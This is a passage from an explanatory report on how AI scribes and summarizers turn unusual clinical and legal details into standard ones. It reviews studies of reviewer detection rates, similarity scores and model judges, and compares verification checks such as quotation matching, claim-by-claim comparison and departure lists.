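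GPT-4's emergency summaries show the influence of a standard format more clearly. Reviewers found 48 details that the model had invented. Fifteen of these filled gaps where the hospital had removed identifying information for privacy, so the experiment partly caused them. In the most serious case, the model wrote that a patient with a migraine had vertigo, "likely due to a stroke".

Of the other 33 inventions, 27 were follow-up appointments, advice on when to return, or instructions about medicines. Discharge summaries usually contain these, but the original notes did not. These additions made the output more like a standard document without replacing anything in the source, as did the physical examination that a scribe added to a telephone consultation.

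Models can also add unsupported content when they summarize research. In *Faithful by Design*, a different Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. The prompts limited the models to information in each trial's record. One annotator scored 51 of the outputs on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (clear failure) to 3 (fully faithful).

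The models did worst on avoiding unsupported claims, with an average of 1.55, and next worst on accurate numbers, with 2.29. They scored 2.71 for balanced reporting, which Williams interprets as a tendency to present results favorably. This is the study's only evidence that the errors leaned one way, and it is weak because the score is close to the maximum and the study doesn't report how often summaries were too unfavorable.

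### A splint that the doctor rejected

One error in the scribe audit did not fit any of the categories that Fox and colleagues had taken from earlier research. A doctor proposed a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, and immediately changed the plan: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Two of the three scribes recorded the spica as treatment the patient had received, one with the words "Thumb spica applied".

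The note is wrong because the doctor had chosen a wrist brace. The error would count as normalization only if the spica were the usual treatment for that patient's problem and the brace were unusual. Fox and colleagues don't say which device is usual. The spica was also mentioned in the conversation, so a learned default isn't needed to explain the error. The scribes may have kept the first device mentioned and missed the correction.

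Swapping the devices would help distinguish the two explanations. In the swapped version, the doctor would propose a wrist brace, reject it and choose a thumb spica. A scribe that recorded the rejected device in both versions would have trouble with corrections in general. A scribe that recorded the spica in both versions would get the second note right, but its errors would all favor the spica.

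The audit also has too few cases of this error to estimate how often it occurs. The 11 verified findings all came from one consultation and amount to about two distinct mistakes.

### Errors reported from clinics

The evaluations so far used practice consultations, old records or published trials. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested scribes during real appointments. The trial randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. Over two months, physicians used the scribes in roughly 15,000 visits.

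On a five-point scale, physicians in the trial rated the frequency of clinically significant inaccuracies at 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, which corresponds to "occasionally". The trial recorded one mild adverse event. Its accuracy results came from surveys, not from comparing notes with recordings, so they cover only mistakes that physicians noticed and can't show whether those mistakes turned unusual details into standard ones. The trial's main purpose was to measure time spent writing notes, which was 9.5% lower for physicians using Nabla than for those without a scribe.

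In an interview for *Can the Administrative Loads of Physicians be Alleviated by AI-Facilitated Clinical Documentation?*, a physician who used DAX Copilot described patients saying "I did not" and the software recording that they did. The physician had seen this "a lot". Patients deny most of the symptoms a doctor asks about, so this error generally replaces an expected answer with an unexpected one.

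The best-documented false diagnosis comes from England, where the health service uses 27 different AI scribes. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) combines a poll on the attitudes of 4,039 adults with 44 accounts from people who chose to describe their experiences. The poll did not measure errors. In one account, a patient who was also a healthcare professional noticed a wrong diagnosis in a summary and reported it, and the provider eventually corrected it.

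In *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, Stanciuc (2026) describes a test result of "null demyelination", meaning no sign of damage to the insulation around the nerves. The summary said the patient had demyelination, which occurs in multiple sclerosis.

The false diagnosis therefore reached a patient, and the correction confirms the error, but its cause is less certain. The patient blamed the AI scribe but had been told it was a typing error, and Healthwatch England published neither the recording nor the original draft. A speech recognizer, a language model or a person could have dropped the word.

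Whether this error made the note more standard depends on whether "standard" refers to the finding or the wording. Changing "null demyelination" to "demyelination" turned a healthy result into a disease, so the finding became less normal. But the wording may have become more typical, because "demyelination" is common in medical text and "null demyelination" is an odd way to say that there is none.

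Stanciuc describes three other errors from Healthwatch England's warning. In one, a scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name. The report of this error doesn't identify the drugs, so readers can't tell whether the replacement was the more common one. In another, a summary left out a consultant's instruction to request more migraine medication. In the third, a summary said that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, a well-known antidepressant, although the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it.

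### Sorting the errors by direction

The table sorts the examples that describe both the source and the error. The standard detail that replaces the original is a normal or successful result for symptoms, tests and procedures, and the usual treatment for drugs and doses.

| Direction | Source | Note or summary | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward | Abnormal CT scan of the pelvis | Normal scan | Williams and colleagues |
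| Toward | Tiredness and feeling hot | No other significant symptoms | Asgari and colleagues |
| Toward | Swollen, red knees | Patient denied swelling and redness | Fox and colleagues |
| Toward | Urgent contact after sudden weight gain | Routine appointment | Fox and colleagues |
| Toward | Bleeding during a thrombectomy | No complication | Eminovic and colleagues |
| Away | Normal HINTS exam | Abnormal exam | Williams and colleagues |
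| Away | Full dose of paracetamol | Half the dose | Fox and colleagues |
| Away | Ibuprofen for cramps | Nifedipine | Fox and colleagues |
| Away | Temperature of 37°C | 13.7°C | Fox and colleagues |
| Away | Successful thrombectomy | Unsuccessful thrombectomy | Eminovic and colleagues |
| Away | "Null demyelination" | Demyelination | Stanciuc |
| Undeterminable | HbA1c of about 7.7% | 7.0% | Fox and colleagues |
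| Undeterminable | Wrist brace instead of a thumb spica | Thumb spica | Fox and colleagues |
| Undeterminable | One side of the brain | The other side | Eminovic and colleagues |
| Undeterminable | A prescribed drug | A drug with a similar name | Stanciuc |

Five examples move toward the default and six move away from it, but these totals don't show how common each direction is, because researchers and journalists choose examples that are clear or alarming. A temperature of 13.7°C is easier to notice than a false "no complication", so errors away from the default may be easier to find and more likely to appear in print.

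Four of the five evaluations that compared AI outputs with their sources include examples specific enough to sort by direction. The fifth, Williams's study of trial summaries, reports scores without enough detail about individual mistakes. None of the five counted all its errors by direction.

The emergency study comes closest to a full count of errors, but only for inaccuracies. Its reviewers found ten in GPT-4's summaries and described them in six groups. The error about the CT scan clearly moved the summary toward normal, while the one about the HINTS exam clearly moved it away from normal. Two others arguably moved the summary toward what a reader would expect. One made it appear that a patient had taken acetaminophen that the doctor ordered but the patient never received, and the other turned a former drinker who had never smoked into a former smoker. The published descriptions are too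 brief to classify the other six.

The scribe audit offers the best chance of a larger count. Fox and colleagues released all 618 verified findings, each with a quotation from the transcript and a description of the error. The findings represent about 265 distinct mistakes. They withheld the notes because of the scribe companies' terms of service. Someone could still use the descriptions to sort many of the findings by direction, but would need to count the normal and abnormal details in the 142 transcripts before comparing the two directions.

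## Why reviewers and automatic scores miss these changes

Hospitals and courts rely on people to catch AI errors. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a study of official guidance on AI scribes, found that the documents treat clinicians' review as the central safeguard. A model rule in New York's courts similarly requires lawyers to "carefully review" filings they prepare with AI. These safeguards work only if reviewers notice the errors, and a normalized detail is hard to notice because it looks ordinary.

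A lawyer checking the summary of the supply contract would reread the contract if the summary gave a cure period of 300 days, but not if it gave 30 days, because the lawyer expects that figure and it matches the 30 days in the payment clause.

Invented details are often easier to catch because a reviewer can check some of them without rereading the source. A lawyer can search for a cited case and find that it doesn't exist. In *From Process to Evidence* (2026), James Bryan Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, argues that reviewers can spot a fabricated citation but will struggle to detect a misinterpretation or an omission. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) also found misleading summaries harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One described research tools that write reasonable-sounding text and cite real cases that don't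 support it.

Citation-checking software has the same weakness. Williams describes a test of several systems on legal briefs with planted errors. The systems reliably found nonexistent cases and mismatched names, but they did not reliably find misstatements of a case's content. The system that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but more than half of the citations it flagged were correct.

Comparing a summary with its source takes time. The nine transcripts of sworn testimony in Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, averaged about 3,760 lines each. In one of the paper's examples, a summary gives the value of a life insurance policy as $10 million. The transcript supports the amount but doesn't specify life insurance, so a reviewer who checked only the number would miss the unsupported detail.

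Lawyers can also miss changes to their own writing. The blog Midwest Frontier AI quotes a February 2026 court memorandum in which a lawyer explained that AI had helped bring a brief within its word limit. The lawyer "did not notice" before filing that the AI had made changes. Those changes may not have replaced unusual details with standard ones.

### Planted errors in replies to patients

In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary-care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors on average failed to correct two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. Even so, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

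Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, missed signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug. The last error is the closest of the four to normalization, because it replaced a rare, life-threatening complication of diabetes with a common illness. Only five of the 20 doctors caught it.

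But no more than seven doctors caught any of the other errors, including the misspelled drug name. Four errors are too few to show that doctors miss plausible mistakes more often than obvious ones. The doctors may simply not have been reading closely, since 35% to 45% of them sent each faulty draft unedited. The researchers suggest the doctors became less vigilant because most drafts were fine. Reviewers of contract summaries would face the same problem if unusual terms were rare.

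### Why detection rates vary

Reviewers have caught far more errors in other studies.

| Reviewers and task | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| Primary-care doctors editing AI replies | About 33% |
| People without medical training checking radiology reports | 38% |
| Doctors from other specialties checking the same reports | 66% |
| Radiologists checking the same reports | 78% to 80% |
| Senior radiologists checking 200 other reports with planted errors | 89% |

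The middle three rows come from *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, and the last from a study described in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*. In both studies the readers were looking for errors, whereas Biro's doctors were answering messages. The kinds of error also differed, so the table can't show how much the task mattered.

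Medical knowledge helped in the Chinese study, but it may help less with catching normalization. Experts expect the usual value more strongly, and in the bottle-supply contract that Arbel and Hoffman studied, custom misled lawyers more than lay readers.

Reviewers may also accept a wrong answer even when they can see the evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The review found no study that directly tested whether fluent AI-written text has a similar effect.

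Human review still removes many errors. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians frequently correct names, doses and test details in AI drafts, according to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*. Some experts have noticed normalization itself. When 15 surgeons rated AI-written hospital summaries for *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, a few of their low marks for correctness reflected simplified details, such as standardized wording for a medication. But lists of corrections don't show how many errors the reviewers missed.

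In a small study in *CARE* (2026), three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, compared AI summaries with their sources and edited the summaries. Editing reduced the rate of omissions by about 12 percentage points, whether or not software had flagged possible gaps. The study did not measure altered details.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of plausibility. A clearer test would show some reviewers a summary that changed 4.5 mg to 50 mg and others a summary that changed 50 mg to 4.5 mg. If plausible errors are harder to notice, fewer reviewers would catch the change to 50 mg, the more plausible dose. For legal AI, James Bryan Williams found that existing studies measure how often tools fail but not how likely someone is to catch the failure.

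### How an average hides rare errors

Suppose a company has 1,000 contracts, 980 with a 30-day cure period and 20 with an unusual one. One system always writes 30 days, while another reads each contract but occasionally makes mistakes.

| System | Correct on 980 ordinary contracts | Correct on 20 atypical contracts | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes 30 days | 100% | 0% | 98% |
| Reads each contract | 95% | 90% | 94.9% |

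The system that always writes 30 days gets a higher overall score, even though it gets every unusual term wrong and could give the same answers without reading the contracts.

A spot check could easily give the same impression. A reviewer who picked 50 of the contracts at random would have about a 35% chance of getting none with an atypical term, in which case the system that always writes 30 days would get a perfect result. Even a reviewer who checked all 1,000 would find only one error in every 50 summaries on average, which makes it hard to stay alert.

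### Why similarity scores barely move

Researchers often score a summary automatically by comparing it with a reference summary that a person wrote. One simple score, a version of ROUGE, doubles the number of words the two texts share and divides the result by their combined length. Suppose the reference is "The customer may terminate if the supplier fails to cure a breach within 10 business days of written notice."

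| Summary | Accurate? | Word-overlap score |
|---|---|---|
| The customer may terminate if the supplier fails to cure a breach within 30 days of written notice. | No | 0.92 |
| If a breach is not fixed 10 business days after written notice, the customer can end the contract. | Yes | 0.59 |

The wrong summary scores much higher because it shares nearly all of the reference's wording. In a full-page summary, the same error would lower the score by less than one percentage point. Farzi and colleagues consider ROUGE and BLEU, another overlap score, inadequate for legal summaries, partly because they don't capture paraphrases or factual accuracy.

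Embedding scores are meant to solve the paraphrase problem by comparing meanings. A model converts words or whole texts into vectors, and the score measures how close the vectors are. BERTScore, a common version, compares texts word by word. But "10" and "30" appear in very similar sentences, so their vectors are likely to be close, and when a summary swaps one for the other, every other word still matches.

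The compression study shows that such scores can reveal little. The table gives results for four of the study's Qwen compressors at four tokens per vector.

| Compressor size | ROUGE | BERTScore | Altered facts correct | Relations correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.969 | 0.997 | 83% | 83% |
| 4 billion | 0.964 | 0.996 | 84% | 83% |
| 8 billion | 0.955 | 0.995 | 83% | 81% |
| 32 billion | 0.982 | 0.998 | 74% | 69% |

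In *When Less is More*, the largest compressor had the best similarity scores and the worst accuracy on facts and relations, so choosing a compressor by its similarity score would have meant choosing the least faithful one. BERTScore varied by only 0.003 across all the sizes. The paper measured similarity and altered facts on different texts, so the table doesn't show how particular errors affected the scores.

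Laban and colleagues compared generic scores with their specialized scores for DELEGATE-52 documents. They separately analyzed about 4,600 edited documents whose length was within 20% of the original, since a large change in length makes damage obvious. The best generic method on these documents was GPT 5.4 acting as a judge. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.474 with the specialized scores, so they explained about 22% of the variance (0.474²). Simple overlap scores explained about 16%, and BERTScore 8%, probably because it processed only the beginning of most documents.

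Overlap scores tended to penalize harmless rewording, while embedding scores and model judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly.

### Judges with the same expectations

A model judge reads the source and the summary and reports any errors it finds. It can catch many alterations but is much worse at noticing omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested eight judge designs on 495 pairs of clinical notes, each pair identical except for an error planted in one note. When the error was an added or altered detail, the judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the error was a missing detail, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

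Normalization can alter a detail or omit one. These results are fairly encouraging for alterations, such as changing 10 days to 30. But dropping "except patent claims" from an indemnity also makes it standard, and a judge would have to notice that something was missing. Fox and colleagues did not report whether the altered details were more or less usual than the originals, and the judges worked without step-by-step reasoning.

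In a separate test, one judge design checked 300 short medical texts without a source to compare them with. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of the correct texts, it flagged 51% of those containing an error. A judge used this way has only general medical knowledge to check against, so it might approve the incorrect 50 mg of naltrexone and flag the correct 4.5 mg.

Even a judge model that has the source may share the summarizer's expectations. If both models read the same smudged letter, both may conclude that the dose is 50 mg because they expect that dose.

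If a summarizer changed 20 unusual terms, and a judge model's errors overlapped with the summarizer's as much as Wu and Xiao found between two models, the judge would miss about 16 of the changes, compared with about six if the errors were unrelated. Wu and Xiao measured the overlap on answering questions, not checking summaries, so this is only an illustration.

Different models don't always miss the same errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. Litvak did not count false alarms, so we don't know how many correct passages a person would have to recheck to find those 93 errors.

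### Errors in human work

People also write inaccurate notes and summaries. Fox and colleagues used AI models to compare 98 clinician-written notes with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts. Some notes also made a doctor's tentative remark definite, such as by recording "i think you've got a little contusion" as a firm diagnosis.

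These figures don't show that clinicians make more errors than AI scribes. The companion audit found a lower rate in AI notes but used a stricter definition of error, while this comparison included facts that a clinician might reasonably leave out.

Human error rates are also high in radiology. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* cites rates as high as 15% to 20% in busy departments, and notes that even experienced radiologists can miss up to 10% of subtle but consequential errors when they check reports.

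*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* compares AI drafts with doctors' notes more directly. An audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions and one invention. Six doctors had also written notes for the same cases by hand, and 21 of the 36 corresponding notes left out the same item as the AI draft. The invention was a splint and dressing that nobody had applied, and all but the least experienced of the six doctors removed it when they edited the draft.

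For contracts, the closest comparison measures drafting. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that lawyers produced reliable first drafts 56.7% of the time, compared with 70% for the best individual lawyer and 73.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best AI tool. But favoring standard terms may help a model in drafting, since clients often need standard wording, while it would hurt the model in summarizing a contract whose parties had negotiated different terms.

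## Checks that catch departures from the standard

Instructions, retraining and context-aware decoding can make a model less likely to replace an unusual detail, but they won't prevent every change. Reviewers seldom question a value that looks ordinary, so a good check compares each important detail with the source, whether or not it looks suspicious.

In this invented example, a clinic scans a letter about a patient with chronic pain and heart failure, then has a model summarize it. Three unusual details from the letter are reproduced incorrectly.

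| Letter | Text produced from the scan | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Naltrexone 4.5 mg once a day | Unchanged | Naltrexone 50 mg once a day |
| Heartbeat felt on the right side of the chest | Heartbeat felt on the left side of the chest | Heartbeat felt on the left |
| Phone the clinic the same day if weight rises by 2 kg | Unchanged | Mention any weight gain at the next appointment |

The summarizing model changed the dose, and the software that read the scan changed the heart's side to the left because that is where the heart lies in almost everyone. The summary paraphrases the advice on weight gain wrongly but quotes the letter's exact sentence beside it.

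### Listing departures before summarizing

One check compares the source with a standard and lists every difference before the model writes the summary. The standard is a reference dose range for a medicine, and usually the company's own template for a contract. If the source gives a naltrexone dose of 4.5 mg, the software finds that the usual dose is 50 mg and lists 4.5 mg as a departure. The summary must then preserve that dose, but the software doesn't have to decide whether it is right.

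A contract comparison should run in both directions. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes a method that tests whether a contract contains each point in a template clause, then whether the template contains each point in the contract's clause. The first test finds standard terms missing from the contract, such as a waiver of consequential damages, and the second finds additions, such as an exclusion for patent claims.

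Software can also check whether a contract contradicts itself. *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (2025) describes a test of ContractCheck, a rule-based program, on a contract for the sale of a company's shares. Researchers planted inconsistencies in the contract. For example, one clause said that the seller owned all the shares, but they changed a warranty to say 90%. ContractCheck found every planted inconsistency, although the test covered only one contract, made largely of standard clauses. When the program finds such a conflict, a summary can report both figures instead of silently choosing one.

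In the clinic letter, the list would include the dose but not the side of the heartbeat, because the scanned text already gives the usual side. It would include the advice on weight gain only if the clinic had standard advice to compare it with. The main drawback is having to maintain a separate standard for each type of document.

The support for comparing a contract with a template is mostly professional judgement. When researchers asked models to find any flaw in a contract, the best model flagged nearly every contract. A template gives the model a more definite task, but there seem to be no published figures on how many atypical terms the comparison finds.

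### Comparing two readings of the same page

Two recognition programs process the same scan or recording, and software marks each word where their outputs differ. A person then checks those words against the page or recording. If one program reads "left" in the clinic letter and the other reads "right", the disagreement exposes the error. The check requires a second run of the software and time to settle disagreements.

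*Consensus Entropy* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tests a version of this check that compares whole transcripts. It assumes that correct transcripts of an image resemble one another and that wrong ones differ. It scored 48 to 51 out of 100 at sorting 1,000 PDF pages by transcript quality, compared with 36 to 40 for asking a model to judge each transcript. A fuller system, which combined several transcripts and sent only 7.3% of images to a stronger model, improved results on reading tasks by 8.2%.

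A score for the whole page is too coarse to catch a wrong dose, because one wrong digit barely changes the score. With two of the three models tested, the judge did better than the comparison on pages that people had rated nearly perfect. Software should list each difference in a dose or deadline separately.

The assumption that errors differ is also doubtful for normalization. If two vision-language models both assign "left" a high probability, both may output it by mistake, and comparing them will not reveal the error. A traditional OCR program is a better check because it relies much less on which words are likely, but nobody appears to have measured how often comparing its output with a model's exposes a changed dose. Speech has no equally independent alternative, so the comparison should at least use transcripts from before a language model tidies them.

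### Exact quotations with a location

In this check, the model supports each statement with a short quotation and its location, such as a page or clause number. Ordinary software then searches that location for the exact words. If the model gives the wrong dose and supports it with the quotation "naltrexone 50 mg once a day", the search fails because those words are not in the letter.

Software that matches quotations to the source can ignore line breaks and capital letters, but it must keep decimal points, because 4.5 mg and 45 mg are different doses. It should reject quotations with words left out of the middle, since the missing words could include "not" or "except patent claims". The quotation's location also matters. A contract's payment clause might contain "within 30 days of written notice", which would match but wouldn't support a statement about the cure period.

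Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 questions about four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to attach an exact quotation to every clinical claim. Software checked the wording of the quotations, and a model judged whether they supported every part of each claim. The table gives results for five of the models. The last column also counts claims whose missing support turned up in a search of the same guideline sections.

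| Model | Claims with a matching quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Claims supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 almost always quoted correctly, but its quotations fully supported little more than a third of its claims. In one answer it recommended low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but its quotation gave only the dose and purpose, not the week. Many of the claims without full support in their quotations had support elsewhere in what the model had read. A failed check therefore often means that the quotation is incomplete rather than that the claim is wrong, but reviewers still have to look at each failure. Telling the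 models to quote support for every point helped most of them, but some claims still lacked full support.

Of roughly 7,000 claims with a matching quotation, only two contradicted what they quoted. But the sources were official guidelines, which mostly contain standard advice, so even a model that favored standard advice would rarely contradict them. The result therefore doesn't show how often a model would quote the letter's advice to phone the same day and then paraphrase it as a routine matter. For doses, deadlines and urgent instructions, it is safest to show the quotation instead of a paraphrase.

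### Tracing planted errors through citations

In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) tested whether citations help expose wrong evidence. Their system answers questions about rare neuromuscular diseases using a database of research findings, each linked to a publication. They planted 15 false statements in the evidence, including the claim that corticosteroids, a standard treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, are harmful in that disease.

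| Result for 15 planted statements | Number |
|---|---|
| Answer stayed medically correct | 12 |
| Answer repeated the false statement | 2 |
| Answer mixed false and correct information | 1 |
| Researchers could trace the evidence | 15 |

The researchers count the 12 correct answers as successful resistance. In a summary, the same behavior would be a failure, because the model would have replaced the source's content with what is usually true. The model may not have relied on its own knowledge for all 12 answers, since the rest of the evidence could also have outweighed one false statement.

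Tracing was possible 15 out of 15 times, but that doesn't mean a busy clinician would do it. Only 37% of the system's claims had a citation in the text, and a reader would have to consult a stored list of evidence to trace the rest.

The study also found that software should check whether citations are real. Three judge models rated answers without usable citations an average of 4.3 out of 5 for verifiability, close to the 4.6 they gave answers with verified citations. After the models received a report on which citations existed and were relevant, their average rating for answers without usable citations fell to 1.4.

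### Checking one statement at a time

A claim-by-claim check splits the summary into single statements and has a model compare each one with the source. The model's instructions have to define agreement strictly. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) instructs the model to count a different value, drug or degree of certainty as a contradiction, and not to use outside clinical knowledge to judge whether a claim is plausible. Under these rules, a summary that changes a naltrexone dose to 50 mg fails, even though 50 mg is the usual dose. The weight-gain paraphrase also fails, even though its quotation is exact.

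*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest clinical test of this approach. The system breaks a hospital summary into statements, retrieves up to 50 related facts from the patient's record for each statement, and labels it as supported, not supported or not addressed. In one example, a summary said that a patient was put on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The system labeled this as not supported because the nursing notes gave a procedure as the reason.

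Clinicians gave verdicts on 13,290 statements about 100 patients. For AI-written summaries, the system agreed with the clinicians' combined verdict on up to 92.7% of sentences, while individual clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7%.

Those figures come mainly from statements that were correct. Agreement among the clinicians fell to between 31% and 34% on statements from AI-written summaries that at least one of them had marked as unsupported. Part of that drop comes from excluding every statement that all the clinicians accepted. Even so, the clinicians had the most trouble agreeing on wrong statements, which are the ones these checks are meant to catch.

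The system cannot find omissions, because it starts from what the summary contains. To catch a lost exception, the check must also search the summary for each item on the list of departures. The system cannot detect mistakes in the record either, because it treats the record as true.

The closest legal test covers extracted clauses rather than summaries. Yadav and Gurugubelli ran four models on 510 contracts. Even when a model had found the right clause, the model grading the answers marked the content wrong for 67% to 74% of numeric clauses, compared with 29% to 35% of clauses about dates and durations. The scoring was strict, and across all clause types most errors were about a clause's scope rather than a wrong figure.

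They then built a system in which one AI agent challenges each extraction and another defends it using only exact quotations. On 120 contracts, the system reduced invented clauses by 45%. That figure doesn't measure how many altered values the system corrected.

### Matching numbers, sides and defined terms

Software can extract every number, unit, negation and side of the body from the source and the summary, then compare the two lists. It must keep each value attached to its subject. A search of the supply contract for "30 days" would match the payment clause, so the software must look for a cure period of 30 days. It must also recognize that 0.2 kg and 200 g are equal.

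The comparison should run in both directions here too. Looking for the summary's values in the letter shows that the 50 mg isn't there, and the reverse check shows that "same day" and "2 kg" are missing from the summary.

Negations are harder to detect because writers express them in many ways. A list containing "no", "not" and "denies" would miss the "null" in "null demyelination". The software can attach the contract's definition wherever a defined term such as "Notice" appears, so the reader doesn't assume the ordinary meaning.

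Amazon's online pharmacy has published the best evidence from daily use. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, a system that helps technicians turn a prescriber's directions into instructions for the patient. It mentions the danger of a technician typing "once daily" when the prescriber wrote "once weekly" for methotrexate.

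MEDIC uses a small language model to divide the prescriber's directions and the technician's version into parts, such as dose, route and frequency. Software then compares the two part by part and flags differences. MEDIC flagged 95.1% of past errors that pharmacists had caught. It performed less well in live use, though the researchers don't give a figure.

The 95.1% may not hold for the plausible errors that pharmacists miss, because pharmacists had already noticed every error in that test. But a part-by-part comparison doesn't depend on plausibility, so it should catch "daily" written for "weekly" as reliably as it catches an absurd dose.

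MEDIC also suggests directions but stops when it finds a problem, such as a missing frequency, two values for one part, or a conflict with its drug database. It made no suggestion in about 20% of cases. The table compares MEDIC with a larger model trained on 1.5 million past directions. The figures are for errors that would need correction before reaching the patient.

| Prescriptions | Errors by the larger model for each MEDIC error |
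|---|---|
| All 1,200 in the test | 1.51 |
| Those for which MEDIC made a suggestion | 0.58 |

The larger model was more accurate on the cases that MEDIC answered. MEDIC made fewer errors overall because it gave no answer on the difficult cases, which the larger model answered with misleadingly high confidence.

When the pharmacy introduced MEDIC, errors in directions that pharmacists had to send back fell by 33% compared with the previous software. This was a before-and-after comparison of the whole system, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of matching. MEDIC takes only about 0.2 seconds per prescription on ordinary computers. It handles only electronic directions with one dose and one frequency. These make up over 98% of the pharmacy's directions but exclude some of the riskiest.

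The drug database could itself turn unusual details into standard ones, because it stores preferred wording, such as "chew" instead of "take", and the system can use it to fill in missing information. A hospital that copies this design should make the software label anything it adds.

### Dose alerts and reading orders back

A dose alert warns the prescriber when a prescription falls outside a reference range. If the alert runs on the summary of the clinic letter, it misses the wrong dose of 50 mg because that is a usual dose, and it would have flagged the correct 4.5 mg. Alerts are therefore more useful on the source, where they can add unusual doses to the list of departures. But frequent alerts about deliberately unusual doses take up prescribers' time and may teach them to dismiss warnings.

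Reading an order back means repeating the recorded drug, dose and frequency to the prescriber, who confirms or corrects them. This compares the record with what the prescriber intended, so it can catch errors in the original document as well as in the summary. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* reports that 70% of the medication errors that harm patients arise at the prescribing stage. The other checks cannot correct these errors because they rely on the source being correct.

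Reading an order back takes only a moment, but the prescriber has to be available and listening. A prescriber who expects the usual dose may confirm it out of habit. Using read-back with AI-written notes is a matter of professional judgement, extended from ordinary clinical practice.

Some evidence supports combining software warnings with a person's review. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* describes an experiment in which a model and a physician together detected significantly more medication errors than either did alone. The errors were unsafe prescriptions, not changes made by a summary.

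### Aiming human review at the departures

A reviewer who has to check a whole summary may save no time by using AI. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports and rated them about as good as their own. The software displayed each section of text beside the matching chart, which helped them find information, but their review time didn't fall because they were still responsible for each report and had to verify all of it.

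In a targeted review, the reviewer gets a short list of departures from the standard. Each entry shows the source's exact words, the summary's version and a link to the page or recording. The reviewer checks whether the two versions match and decides whether to query any doubtful values.

In *VeriFact*, three clinicians judged each statement, and the judgements took 1,618 hours in all, or about 2.4 minutes each. At that rate, checking every statement in a 30-statement summary would take about 73 minutes, while checking only three departures from the standard would take about seven. The clinicians had to search hospital records, so a linked page should make both checks faster.

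The drawback is that the reviewer will probably not look at anything missing from the list, so aimed review can be no better than the software that makes the list. Checking a few unlisted items at random would help show what that software misses. There is evidence that full review takes time and misses errors, but the claim that aimed review catches more of them is still a judgement.

### Which checks catch the errors in the letter

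In the table, we assume that each check works as intended and that all checks except the comparison of two readings use the text produced from the scan.

| Check | Naltrexone dose | Side of the heartbeat | Weight-gain advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of departures, compared with the summary | Caught | Missed | Caught only if standard advice exists |
| Two readings of the page | Missed, because both are correct | Caught if they disagree | Missed, because both are correct |
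| Exact quotation | Caught unless the model quotes 4.5 mg | Missed | Missed, because the quotation is correct |
| Claim-by-claim comparison | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Matching values in both directions | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Dose alert on the summary | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Reading orders back | Caught if the prescriber notices | Missed | Caught if the clinic reads back advice |
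| Human review of the listed departures | Caught | Missed unless the two readings add it to the list | Caught only if listed |

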